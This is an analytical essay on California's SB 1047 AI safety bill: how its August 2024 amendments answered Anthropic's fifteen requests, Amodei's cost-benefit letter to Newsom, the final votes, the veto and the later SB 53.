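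The earlier date created a problem of its own, because the binding rules for auditors were not due until January 1, 2027. Unless GovOps finished early, auditors would have spent the first year following "best practices" in a field that had hardly any. This may have been an oversight. The audit provisions show other signs of haste: they tell auditors to follow the regulations issued under subdivision (d), which concerns operation counts, when the audit regulations come under subdivision (e). The clause on fines likewise singles out auditors who violate paragraph (6), which is about developers publishing reports, when the ban on auditors' misrepresentations is in paragraph (7). (An auditor who lied would still have been liable, because the same clause covers any other intentional violation.)

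Anthropic may not have thought that earlier and stricter audits made the bill worse. In its August letter, it named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable, and thought that good implementation could produce well-defined standards for them. It was concerned that auditors had to check compliance with every requirement in the section, including the duty of reasonable care. A private firm would therefore judge each year, before any harm had occurred, whether a developer was being careful enough under rules written by GovOps.

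### "In all but name"

Ball's strongest evidence is that the enrolled text gave GovOps the same power over guidance that had been planned for the FMD, in almost the same words. The FMD's guidance could have included "more specific components of or requirements under" a developer's duties. Developers still had to "consider" the guidance, and Ball predicted that the guidelines would become de facto rules whether or not they had the force of law.

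Suppose GovOps recommends a particular test for biological weapons risk, and a developer studies the recommendation, decides that its own test is better and writes down why. Because the developer has considered the guidance, departing from it is not in itself a violation. But the auditor must still decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and may well start from the recommended test. The developer can also reject the auditor's recommendations, but the Attorney General will then have a report criticizing it, and can ask a court for an injunction, using the state's guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. Running the recommended test might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, much less than that dispute, so many developers would probably just run it.

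So Ball's prediction was reasonable, though the enrolled text weakened the guidance in some ways. GovOps had to keep it consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which made it harder for California to impose its own theory of AI safety, although the words "at a minimum" left GovOps room to go further than the federal bodies. Developers also had to consider industry best practices, so a company that disagreed with GovOps could cite what its competitors did. The FMD's proposed jury instructions would have had to address how to use its regulations in court, but the four factors that replaced them do not mention the state's rules.

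Anthropic's conclusion was milder than Ball's. It thought the guidance and mandatory audits together would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to worry about.

The sponsors answered that the amendments had scaled the agency down. Calvin wrote that the FMD's removal responded to people who feared "excessive institutional overhead", and that an existing agency would now do the essential work. That addresses the cost and size of a new bureaucracy, but Ball had objected to its power over developers. Calvin's statement that the three most important responsibilities had survived somewhat supports Ball on that point, though Ball overstated his case by ignoring the rest of the FMD's work. The state kept most of its power to write rules but lost the office that would have helped enforce them, which is nearly the reverse of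 what someone worried about weak enforcement would have wanted.

Removing the FMD also did little to change the impression that the bill created a regulator. In June, California State Assembly staff had described the FMD as overseeing developers' risk assessments. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom similarly described the Board as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". The Board could approve or block GovOps's rules, but the enrolled text gave it no power to inspect a model, demand a developer's records or take anyone to court.

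## What became of the other requests, and how much of the change was Anthropic's doing?

Five of Anthropic's fifteen requests concerned enforcement, liability, the FMD, perjury and the deletion of models. The other ten ranged from cloud prices to the definition of a catastrophe. The legislature granted three of them more or less in full, partly granted four, and refused three.

### Prices and customer checks

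Section 22605 of the July text, in LegiScan's copy, would have required anyone selling access to a covered model or a large computing cluster to publish a uniform price schedule. Cluster operators could still have given discounts to universities and public bodies. The legislature deleted the section, so the enrolled text skips from 22604 to 22606. Calvin wrote that startups as well as larger companies had warned of unintended consequences. The startups' warnings must have been hard to ignore, because Wiener had defended the section as a way to help them.

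The customer checks in section 22604 stayed in the bill. Operators would have shown their records to the Attorney General instead of the FMD. They would also have been allowed to ask corporate customers for company contact details, to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data.

Anthropic lost this request, but cloud companies still gained from the revision, mainly through a change to the fines. The July text capped fines for both cloud companies and developers at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. A cloud company that failed to check a customer could therefore have owed more than $10 million the first time. The enrolled text capped the fine for a first failure at $50,000, unless it led to harm or an imminent risk.

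### Whistleblowers and contractors

Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements about an SSP or noncompliance with it. The enrolled text kept the July text's broader protection, which covered employees who reported a breach of any of the developer's safety duties or warned about dangerous models of any size.

The legislature made some smaller changes. The Labor Commissioner lost the power to sue under the bill, and officials would have had to redact confidential information before publishing an employee's complaint. The redaction requirement partly addressed Anthropic's fear that spurious complaints would leak intellectual property, but Amodei still told Newsom that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

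Anthropic made this request at a bad time. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the Assembly's privacy committee had recommended stronger protections in June, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published an open letter about AI risks. Wiener promised the committee that he would expand them and did so in the July 3 amendments. The earlier version had protected only reports that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. Three weeks after the amendments, Anthropic asked him to return to something close to that version.

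Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, urged the Speaker of the Assembly not to let the bill pass, but told him they would support its whistleblower section.

Anthropic had more success with the rules for contractors, which were also new in July. The July text required every contractor and subcontractor to set up an anonymous process for internal complaints. Anthropic had pointed out that, read literally, this included the caterer. The enrolled text required only the developer to run such a process and to open it to contractors' employees who worked on covered models. Contractors still could not silence or punish their own employees.

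Anthropic had asked the legislature to remove every whistleblower requirement that mentioned contractors. The compromise seems better than the request because it spares contractors such as caterers the paperwork but still protects contractors' employees who work on a dangerous model.

### Tests, and the model nobody could test

Anthropic had complained that the bill required too much precision about test procedures and required it too early. The legislature accepted the second complaint and moved the requirement for replicable detail from the plan written before training to records made before release. It also softened the requirement with the words "as and when reasonably possible". The records would still have needed enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

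The catch-22 came from a carelessly worded requirement that developers assess whether a covered model could cause a critical harm before "using" it at all. On a strict reading, nobody could run the model to find out whether it was safe to run. The enrolled text exempted use exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. It did not limit who could do the evaluating, so the exemption presumably applied to outside testers too.

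The legislature put the same wording into the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk. This extended the ban to most in-house use, a change developers had less reason to welcome.

### What counts as a critical harm

The catch-all that Anthropic wanted removed stayed in the bill word for word. The legislature did not exclude military and intelligence operations either, but it added a narrower exception in section 22603(j). A developer's safety duties would not apply to a product or service to the extent that those duties "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract.

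If the Army buys a model under a contract that doesn't mention safety testing, the contract doesn't conflict with the bill, so the developer keeps all its duties. Anthropic had wanted to ensure that a company could not be liable for the government's authorized use of force, and the exception does not do that.

The legislature also changed parts of the definition that Anthropic had left alone. The July text covered cyberattacks for which a model gave precise instructions, and the enrolled text added attacks that a model carried out itself. The legislature also narrowed the exclusion for publicly available information to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin gives the example of a model that synthesizes obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a biological weapon. The resulting harm would still count even though the papers are public.

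That last change goes back to June, when California State Assembly staff called the exclusion imperfect, partly because it did not deal with online information that had come from an advanced AI model. Wiener had promised to keep working on it.

### Fine-tuning

Anthropic had proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted only the $10 million figure. It also kept the old threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so a fine-tune had to meet both thresholds.

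At $1 per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have made no difference unless the price of computing fell by about two-thirds or GovOps lowered the operation threshold.

At that price, the enrolled text was looser than Anthropic's proposal for small models and stricter for large ones:

| Cost of the original model | Anthropic's threshold | Enrolled text |
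|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $300 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $30 million |

The $10 million figure also appears in the definition of a covered model derivative, where it probably should not. A smaller fine-tune counted as a derivative, and so remained the original developer's responsibility, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading of the definition, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

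This could have been a serious gap, because even cheap fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Assembly staff had noted in June that, according to OpenAI, its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples. The staff estimated that as about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for training GPT-4.

A court might have closed the gap, because the SSP still had to address modifications made after training and a judge could find that the original model had materially enabled the harm. Calvin explains the floor only as exempting people who fine-tune for less than $10 million, so probably no one meant to relieve the original developer of its duties.

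### Publishing SSPs and reporting incidents

The July text required developers to send their SSPs to the FMD but did not require publication. The enrolled text followed Anthropic's request and required a public version, allowing redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. Anthropic had suggested that developers keep a copy for five years, but the legislature required them to keep the full version for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

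Anthropic had hoped that publication would replace most filing with the state. Under the amended bill, developers would still have sent the Attorney General their yearly statements and incident reports, and the full SSP on request. But the amendments did add public reporting, which the July text had not offered outsiders, and Lofgren and Eshoo praised it as a gain for transparency.

The deadline for reporting a safety incident remained 72 hours. Only the recipient changed, from the FMD to the Attorney General.

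### Was the result "halfway"?

Amodei told Newsom that the bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The outcomes of all fifteen requests give a rough check on that. The section numbers refer to the enrolled text and, except for the FMD, to the Business and Professions Code:

| Request | Outcome | Section | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit pre-harm enforcement | Partly adopted | 22606(a) | Fines limited, injunctions not |
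| 2. Make SSP quality a factor in reasonable care | Adopted | 22606(b) | Also applies before harm |
| 3. Eliminate the FMD; let GovOps raise the threshold | Partly adopted | Government Code 11547.6 | GovOps keeps several FMD powers and can also lower the threshold |
| 4. Delete uniform pricing | Adopted | Former 22605 | Deleted |
| 5. Delete customer checks | Refused | 22604 | Kept, with lower fines |
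| 6. Narrow whistleblower protection | Refused | 22607(a) | Scope largely unchanged |
| 7. Expect less of test procedures | Partly adopted | 22603(a)(3)(C), (b)(2) | Replicable detail due later |
| 8. Fix the testing catch-22 | Adopted | 22603(b) | Evaluation exempted |
| 9. Remove perjury | Adopted | 22603(f) | Unsworn statement |
| 10. Exclude military use; drop the catch-all | Partly adopted | 22602(g), 22603(j) | Catch-all kept; narrow exception for federal contracts |
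| 11. Publish a redacted SSP | Adopted | 22603(a)(5), (7) | Some filing remains |
| 12. Drop whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly adopted | 22607(a), (d), (e) | No separate complaint process |
| 13. Set a new fine-tuning threshold | Partly adopted | 22602(e) | $10 million, without the 10% |
| 14. Replace deletion with "full securing" | Partly adopted | 22606(a)(4) | Neither one named |
| 15. Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused | 22603(g) | Still 72 hours |

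Of the 15 requests, five were adopted, seven were partly adopted and three were refused. If a partial success counts as half, Anthropic got 8.5 out of 15. Two of the partial successes were minor, since the catch-all stayed and a court could still have ordered deletion. If those two count as refusals, the score falls to 7.5, or half. The six main requests also score half, with two adopted, two partly adopted and two refused.

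So "halfway" was a fair description, at least as a count. The three refusals are also the three examples that Amodei gave Newsom of issues the legislature had not addressed. (He wrote on August 21, a day before the Assembly's last amendments, so he was describing a slightly earlier version.)

One weakness of the count is that it assumes the bill only moved from the July text toward Anthropic's proposal. Some of the August changes were in neither the July text nor Anthropic's requests, including a start date two years earlier for outside audits, injunctions without any condition of harm, and a ban that covered in-house use.

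### Who got the credit

Wiener credited Anthropic publicly on August 15, the day the Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he said the changes did not include everything the company had requested, but "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed". He also called Anthropic a world leader on innovation and safety.

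A day later he credited a wider group. His post, reproduced in Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*, thanks AI developers, startups and academics for their feedback and names no company. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, attributes the amendments to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic".

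Others described the changes as concessions to different companies. The news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* presents them as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, complained that the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

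Wiener's statement is good evidence that he took Anthropic's letter seriously. It is weaker evidence about which changes he would have made without the letter, because he had a reason to credit Anthropic generously. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and the governor might veto it. Naming Anthropic suggested that at least one major developer could accept the bill, and made it more awkward for the company to oppose it.

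### Who else had asked?

Several of the requests were common complaints long before July 23. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already objected to criminal liability, according to the Assembly's June analysis. The Chamber had also used the phrase "catch-22" about the safety determination that earlier versions of the bill required before training. That requirement was gone by July, but a related problem remained.

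Calvin links the elimination of the FMD to unnamed stakeholders who feared too much bureaucracy, and the fine-tuning floor to the needs of open-source developers. Legislative staff had their own doubts about the fine-tuning threshold. The June draft already included the idea of letting a court weigh the quality of an SSP, as material for jury instructions.

For the other six requests, Anthropic is the only party known to have asked. It did badly with these:

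| | Adopted | Partly adopted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others had raised at least part of it, or it was already in the bill (1–4, 7–10, 13) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Only Anthropic is known to have asked (5, 6, 11, 12, 14, 15) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three refusals are in the second row, which suggests that Anthropic succeeded mostly where many others wanted similar changes. The second row may be too long, though, because others may have made some of the same requests. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters about their concerns, and at least one cloud company probably complained about the customer checks.

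Members of Congress probably had little effect on the wording. Eight California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill in a letter dated August 15, the day of the committee vote. Lofgren and Eshoo, who both signed it, wrote to the Speaker only after that vote. They started from nearly the same premise as Anthropic, that the science of AI safety testing was immature, but concluded that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

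### Where Anthropic's letter probably mattered

Some details of the enrolled text are hard to explain without Anthropic's letter. The clearest example is the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, a figure Anthropic had proposed three weeks earlier. Another is the requirement to keep an SSP for five years, though that is a fairly ordinary period for keeping records. The contractor rules had existed for only twenty days when Anthropic objected to them, so few others had had time to complain.

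Many of the August changes had nothing to do with Anthropic. Calvin's overview lists nineteen amendments, of which about ten address points in the July letter. At least three of the others follow up on promises Wiener made to the privacy committee in June. These three concern the Board of Frontier Models, the public computing cluster and the exclusion for public information.

Anthropic also had an advantage over the other large developers because it had said exactly what it wanted. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, said in early August that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Wiener could not win over a company that objected to any state law, or one that thought the bill was beyond repair. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and a few other groups had also attached conditions to their positions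 by June, but none of them trained frontier models.

Neither Wiener nor Anthropic appears to have published an account of how they negotiated the amendments. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's later bill, SB 53, it referred to lessons from SB 1047 but did not describe any talks. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* includes the company's remark that it was proud to have worked with Wiener, but that remark is also about SB 53.

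That leaves timing as the main evidence on the most important change, the new condition on fines. In June, Wiener had promised to rework the bill's enforcement section, but his July 3 version still allowed fines before any harm had occurred. Anthropic objected to this on July 23 in a letter to the chair of the committee that would next decide whether the bill advanced, copied to Wiener. According to BillSponsor, the committee set the bill aside on August 7 and approved it on August 15 with amendments, which included the condition.

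Calvin's overview says only that the condition addressed "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". Opponents had been complaining about harsh penalties since the spring, but those complaints had not persuaded Wiener to limit the fines in July. The most likely new influence in the following six weeks was a detailed offer of support from Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate.

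## Why did Anthropic conclude that the revised bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs?

Anthropic had promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change on its list. The legislature made about half of them, so the promise no longer bound the company, and Dario Amodei had to judge the revised bill on its merits. In Anthropic's August 21 letter to Governor Newsom (Anthropic, 2024), he wrote that the bill had improved "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this.

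Amodei did not quantify the bill's benefits or costs. He wrote that complying was probably feasible for companies like Anthropic, given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse, and that the bill largely exempted smaller developers. Anthropic's work with experts on biodefense and cybersecurity suggested that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. The amendments had also greatly reduced the company's fear that the bill would hinder innovation.

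That last point probably matters most. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on compliance, well above Chris Painter's estimate for testing, the bill would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $400 billion catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points. If it also cost the economy $10 billion a year in lost innovation, it would have to lower that chance by about 2.5 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of a safety plan. Someone who shared Amodei's view of the danger could therefore accept the compliance costs and still oppose the bill because of its effect on innovation.

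### Three benefits

Amodei first discussed the bill's requirement that companies adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP) and be honest about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar policies, but other companies had none or were vague about theirs. He wrote that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its SSP or its test results, and that the bill would fix this "with very little downside".

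This overstates both the problem and the solution. California could already sue over misleading statements under its Unfair Competition Law. The enrolled text, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), banned misleading statements about an SSP only if they already violated another state law. Developers had to keep records of their tests and report the outcome of their risk assessment to the Attorney General in a yearly statement, but they did not have to publish the test results. The bill exempted SSPs and audit reports from the state's public records law but not these yearly statements, so a journalist might have been able to get one. The bill promoted honesty mainly by requiring developers to publish an SSP and an audit report on whether they had followed it.

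Amodei's remark that companies could decide the details of an SSP was only partly true. The bill listed nine requirements for every SSP, and six of them began with "Describes in detail". One was to explain how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous model.

The next benefit he listed was a clearer standard of care. Developers can program AI systems more flexibly than most general-purpose technologies, so he thought they could do much to prevent misuse by others. The bill made clear that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and it tied their liability to the quality of their SSPs. This is the deterrence model from July, and it has the same weakness, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

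Two clauses that Amodei did not mention would have helped a little. One voided any contract that tried to waive liability for violating the bill or shift it to customers. The other made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, so a developer could not have counted on escaping liability by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets.

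The third benefit was a push for safety research. In July, Anthropic had treated the immaturity of the field mainly as a reason for the state to hold back. Amodei now argued that it was also a reason for the law to encourage companies to develop the science of reducing risk instead of investing only in more powerful models. A company that expected a court to examine its SSP would have a reason to work out which risks were foreseeable and to plan its safeguards before its models became dangerous.

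The factors for judging reasonable care partly support this argument, because they included a comparison with other developers' SSPs. If one company published a better test, its competitors would look careless for ignoring it. But a company could also wait for someone else to do the research and copy it, because an SSP as good as everyone else's would probably be enough. The incentive therefore works best if at least one developer does more than the law requires. Anthropic saw itself as that kind of company, and Amodei wrote that he wanted to spread its attitude across the industry.

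### Why the remaining burdens looked manageable

Amodei was still concerned about enforcement before harm occurs. He worried that the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and the auditors might reintroduce some of it, and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill. He also listed three requests that the legislature had refused, on customer checks, incident reports and whistleblowers.

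He wrote that the Attorney General "retains" broad authority to seek injunctions before harm occurs, which is misleading because the August amendments had created most of this power. His claim that pre-harm enforcement as a whole had become much narrower was better supported.

Amodei expected the burdens to be manageable "if the executive branch takes a judicious approach to implementation". He urged the government to focus on catastrophic risks and not use the law for unrelated goals.

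Newsom could have promised only part of this. He could have influenced GovOps's rules through appointments to the Board of Frontier Models. But California's voters elect the Attorney General separately, so he could not have controlled the lawsuits that worried Anthropic. Newsom's term was also due to end in January 2027, the month of the deadline for GovOps's first regulations, so his successors would have overseen almost everything after that.

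The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the state's restraint, though. A 72-hour reporting deadline or a broad whistleblower rule may be annoying, but a company can manage either under any governor. The larger risk was a series of misguided lawsuits, but none could have stopped a release unless a judge agreed.

### Rules for a field that changes quickly

In the rest of the letter, Amodei set out a general position that he hoped would be useful whether or not Newsom signed the bill. He wrote that AI was advancing so fast that some regulation was urgent, but that for the same reason the methods for reducing its risks were changing quickly and often looked more like research problems than established practices. He thought this dilemma helped explain why experts disagreed so much about SB 1047.

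He suggested adaptable regulation that could use outside auditors, shape companies' incentives without prescribing their behavior, or require a safety process without dictating its contents. Prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and automobiles, and he thought they might make more sense for AI once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

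These dates are a problem for Amodei's position. If dangerous capabilities arrived in one year and best practices took three, the public would have to rely on transparency and incentives for the two most uncertain years. He could reply that bad rules would not make those years safer, and that is true of rules that misdirect effort. But a simple requirement to test for biological weapons risk before release would probably have been useful, even if the tests were crude.

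GovOps also looks less threatening because its first binding rules for auditors were due about two years and four months after the letter, around when Amodei thought prescriptive rules might begin to suit the field.

He accepted that catastrophic risks were related to national security and that in theory the federal government might handle them best, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected the federal AI Safety Institute to draw on its work with companies including Anthropic to write non-binding guidance, which he suggested California could use in its own regulations.

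### What any framework would need

The first of Amodei's three essentials for regulating frontier models was transparency about safety and security practices. Companies evidently thought they needed detailed safety plans, but the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed those plans or what their tests had found. Amodei did not mind how a law achieved transparency. He thought transparency would make companies accountable, help them learn from one another and encourage them to compete on safety.

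But transparency alone would let a company publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval. Amodei called this a "very soft incentive" and wanted stronger incentives too. He suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or the regulation of insurance. This went further than the July letter, which had relied on liability. Private regulators and insurance regulation are sensible additions because they could affect a company's behavior before anyone was hurt, even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe.

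Under the enrolled bill, a court could order a developer to improve a weak SSP, which was a more direct remedy. Amodei did not list this remedy among the bill's benefits. The remedy depended on the state's power to judge an SSP before harm occurred, which he counted among the bill's costs.

His last requirement was that a law minimize collateral damage by imposing only the burdens needed to prevent the risk. He feared that people would come to associate preventing AI catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules, which he called one of the worst things that could happen to the field. He blamed part of the opposition to SB 1047 on its proponents, who he thought had underrated this problem until very late.

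Some evidence contradicts that diagnosis. On August 23, after the legislature had removed the pricing rules, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, a business coalition still urged the Assembly to reject the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) acknowledges the changes on perjury and the timing of training, but describes the bill as so flawed at its core that no amount of "fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The coalition objected mainly to liability for what others do with a model and to state regulation of the technology itself. Anthropic wanted to keep the liability, so the "cleaner" bill it preferred would not have won these opponents over. It might still have won over some startups and academics, especially if Wiener had made the changes in the spring.

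### Was it an endorsement?

Amodei presented the letter as a list of pros and cons to help Governor Newsom decide. He did not write that Anthropic supported the bill or ask Newsom to sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, shared the letter on social media and wrote that it "isn't an endorsement" but a view of the bill's costs and benefits, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*.

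Many news outlets reported it as support anyway. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) opens by saying that the company had "announced its support", with some reservations. In Bloomberg's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, Ghaffary (2024) wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill. Nidumolu's Reuters article, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, kept closer to Amodei's words.

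Senator Scott Wiener doesn't seem to have treated Anthropic's letter as an endorsement, though he had good reason to advertise one from a leading developer. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office, named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters but did not mention Anthropic. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the office's release on the final Senate vote, did not mention Anthropic either.

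Clark was right about the letter's form, but in substance it came close to support. Someone who thinks a bill's benefits likely outweigh its costs presumably prefers it to no bill. They might still want a veto if it would lead to a better bill a year later, and Amodei did mention future efforts that might replace SB 1047. But waiting is harder to justify if they think serious misuse could be a year away.

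Anthropic had principled reasons not to endorse SB 1047, since the legislature had not met its condition and Anthropic was unsure of its own verdict. It also had commercial reasons. Nidumolu notes that its backers included Amazon and Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google had raised concerns about the bill. One supporter of the bill, who otherwise liked Anthropic's letter, suspected that conflicts of interest partly explained why the company did not endorse it, but nothing public shows whether they did.

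Clark was warmer on another occasion, calling SB 1047 "a promising first step", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic used stronger language in 2025 about Wiener's next bill, SB 53, writing, "We encourage California to pass it". The August letter contains no similar sentence.

### The amendments of August 22

In his August 21 letter, Amodei assessed the version of the bill that the Appropriations Committee had approved on August 15. The Assembly amended the bill again on August 22.

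The Assembly's clearest change that day was to add the independence rules for members of the Board of Frontier Models. The California Legislature's published copy of that day's version still shows struck-out wording beside its replacement in only one place, the numbering of the Board's seats. The Assembly therefore probably replaced little else, though it could have added sentences elsewhere without striking anything out.

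The independence rules would hardly have changed Amodei's assessment. The enrolled text, which matches the August 22 version in substance, still contained what he had complained about on August 21: the audits, the injunctions and the provisions that the three refused requests sought to change.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI came out against the bill in the same week as Amodei's letter. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists to work on the bill.

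Although OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it backed AB 3211, a California bill by Buffy Wicks on labeling AI-generated content, saying that states had a role to play in such matters. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz called this inconsistent, because AB 3211 would have affected the whole country about as much as SB 1047. OpenAI could answer that biological weapons are clearly a matter of national security, while labels have little to do with it. Amodei accepted a similar premise about national security, so on this point the two companies mainly disagreed about whether Congress would act in time. The Chamber of Commerce insisted that the federal government was already acting, but its example was nonbinding draft guidance for developers. A year later, KQED reported that Congress had still enacted no national AI regulation, which supports Amodei's prediction.

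Google and Meta had both written to Wiener with concerns. Nidumolu gives details only for Meta, which warned that the bill could make California unfavorable for developing and deploying AI. Meta had more to lose than Anthropic because it let the public download many of its models, and the bill required developers to take reasonable care over derivatives they could no longer control. The Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection, giving the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that its developer had left out. The Chamber overstated the risk when it claimed that developers would be "automatically liable" for the result, since a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defense. But the problem was real for open models. Anthropic did not share it because it kept its weights private, so Amodei's view that the burden was feasible for "companies like ours"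 did not extend to companies like Meta.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training very large models, unexpectedly supported the bill on August 27. Ghaffary quotes him calling it a "tough call" that would upset some people. His statement was less detailed than Amodei's letter but much more clearly an endorsement.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the roll call in California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Wicks, who had received Anthropic's July letter, voted for it. Wiener's office announced a count of 49–15, while Ghaffary and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9. The counts probably differ because some members voted late or changed their votes. The Assembly has 80 seats, so the bill needed 41 votes, and the press seems to have reported the count soon after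 it reached that number.

The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day. Wiener's office reported the vote as 29–9, but the tracking site FastDemocracy lists it as 30–9. Nine senators voted no, compared with one in May, even though the amendments had removed much of what the industry had complained about. The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

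## Did later laws adopt what Anthropic had asked for?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, which met most of the requests Anthropic had made in July 2024. The main exception was the request to link a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its safety plan, which would have carried out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

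### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's coverage. It applied only to the most expensive models, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

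Only this last reason resembles Anthropic's. Newsom wrote that the strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and Amodei had told him something similar in August. Both wanted regulation that could adapt, and both thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Anthropic and Newsom disagreed on coverage. Anthropic liked the focus on expensive models and had asked for an agency that could only narrow it. Newsom didn't mention injunctions, customer checks, whistleblowers or any of Anthropic's other remaining complaints. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and called for "proactive guardrails", which fits badly with a law that mostly punishes companies after harm occurs.

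Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's coverage had merit, because no agency could have lowered the bill's $100 million threshold to cover a cheap but dangerous model. But SB 53 has the same gap. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

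### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

SB 53 replaces the safety and security protocol (SSP) with a "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must write, publish and follow. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no standard for the approach. This is very close to Anthropic's request that each company decide the content. A developer can change its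 framework, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. If it redacts anything, it must keep the full text for five years, the period Anthropic had proposed for keeping SSPs.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, even if no harm has occurred. These grounds resemble the short list that Anthropic had proposed for enforcement before harm. Anthropic would also have let the state act on imminent catastrophic risks, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to seek an injunction against a dangerous model. An Attorney General who wanted a court order would have to rely on another law, as Bonta did against OpenAI.

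The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, about the same as SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on honesty because it itself bans misleading statements instead of relying on other state laws. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

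The law creates no Frontier Model Division or Board of Frontier Models. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. This differs slightly from Anthropic's request, which would have let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold.

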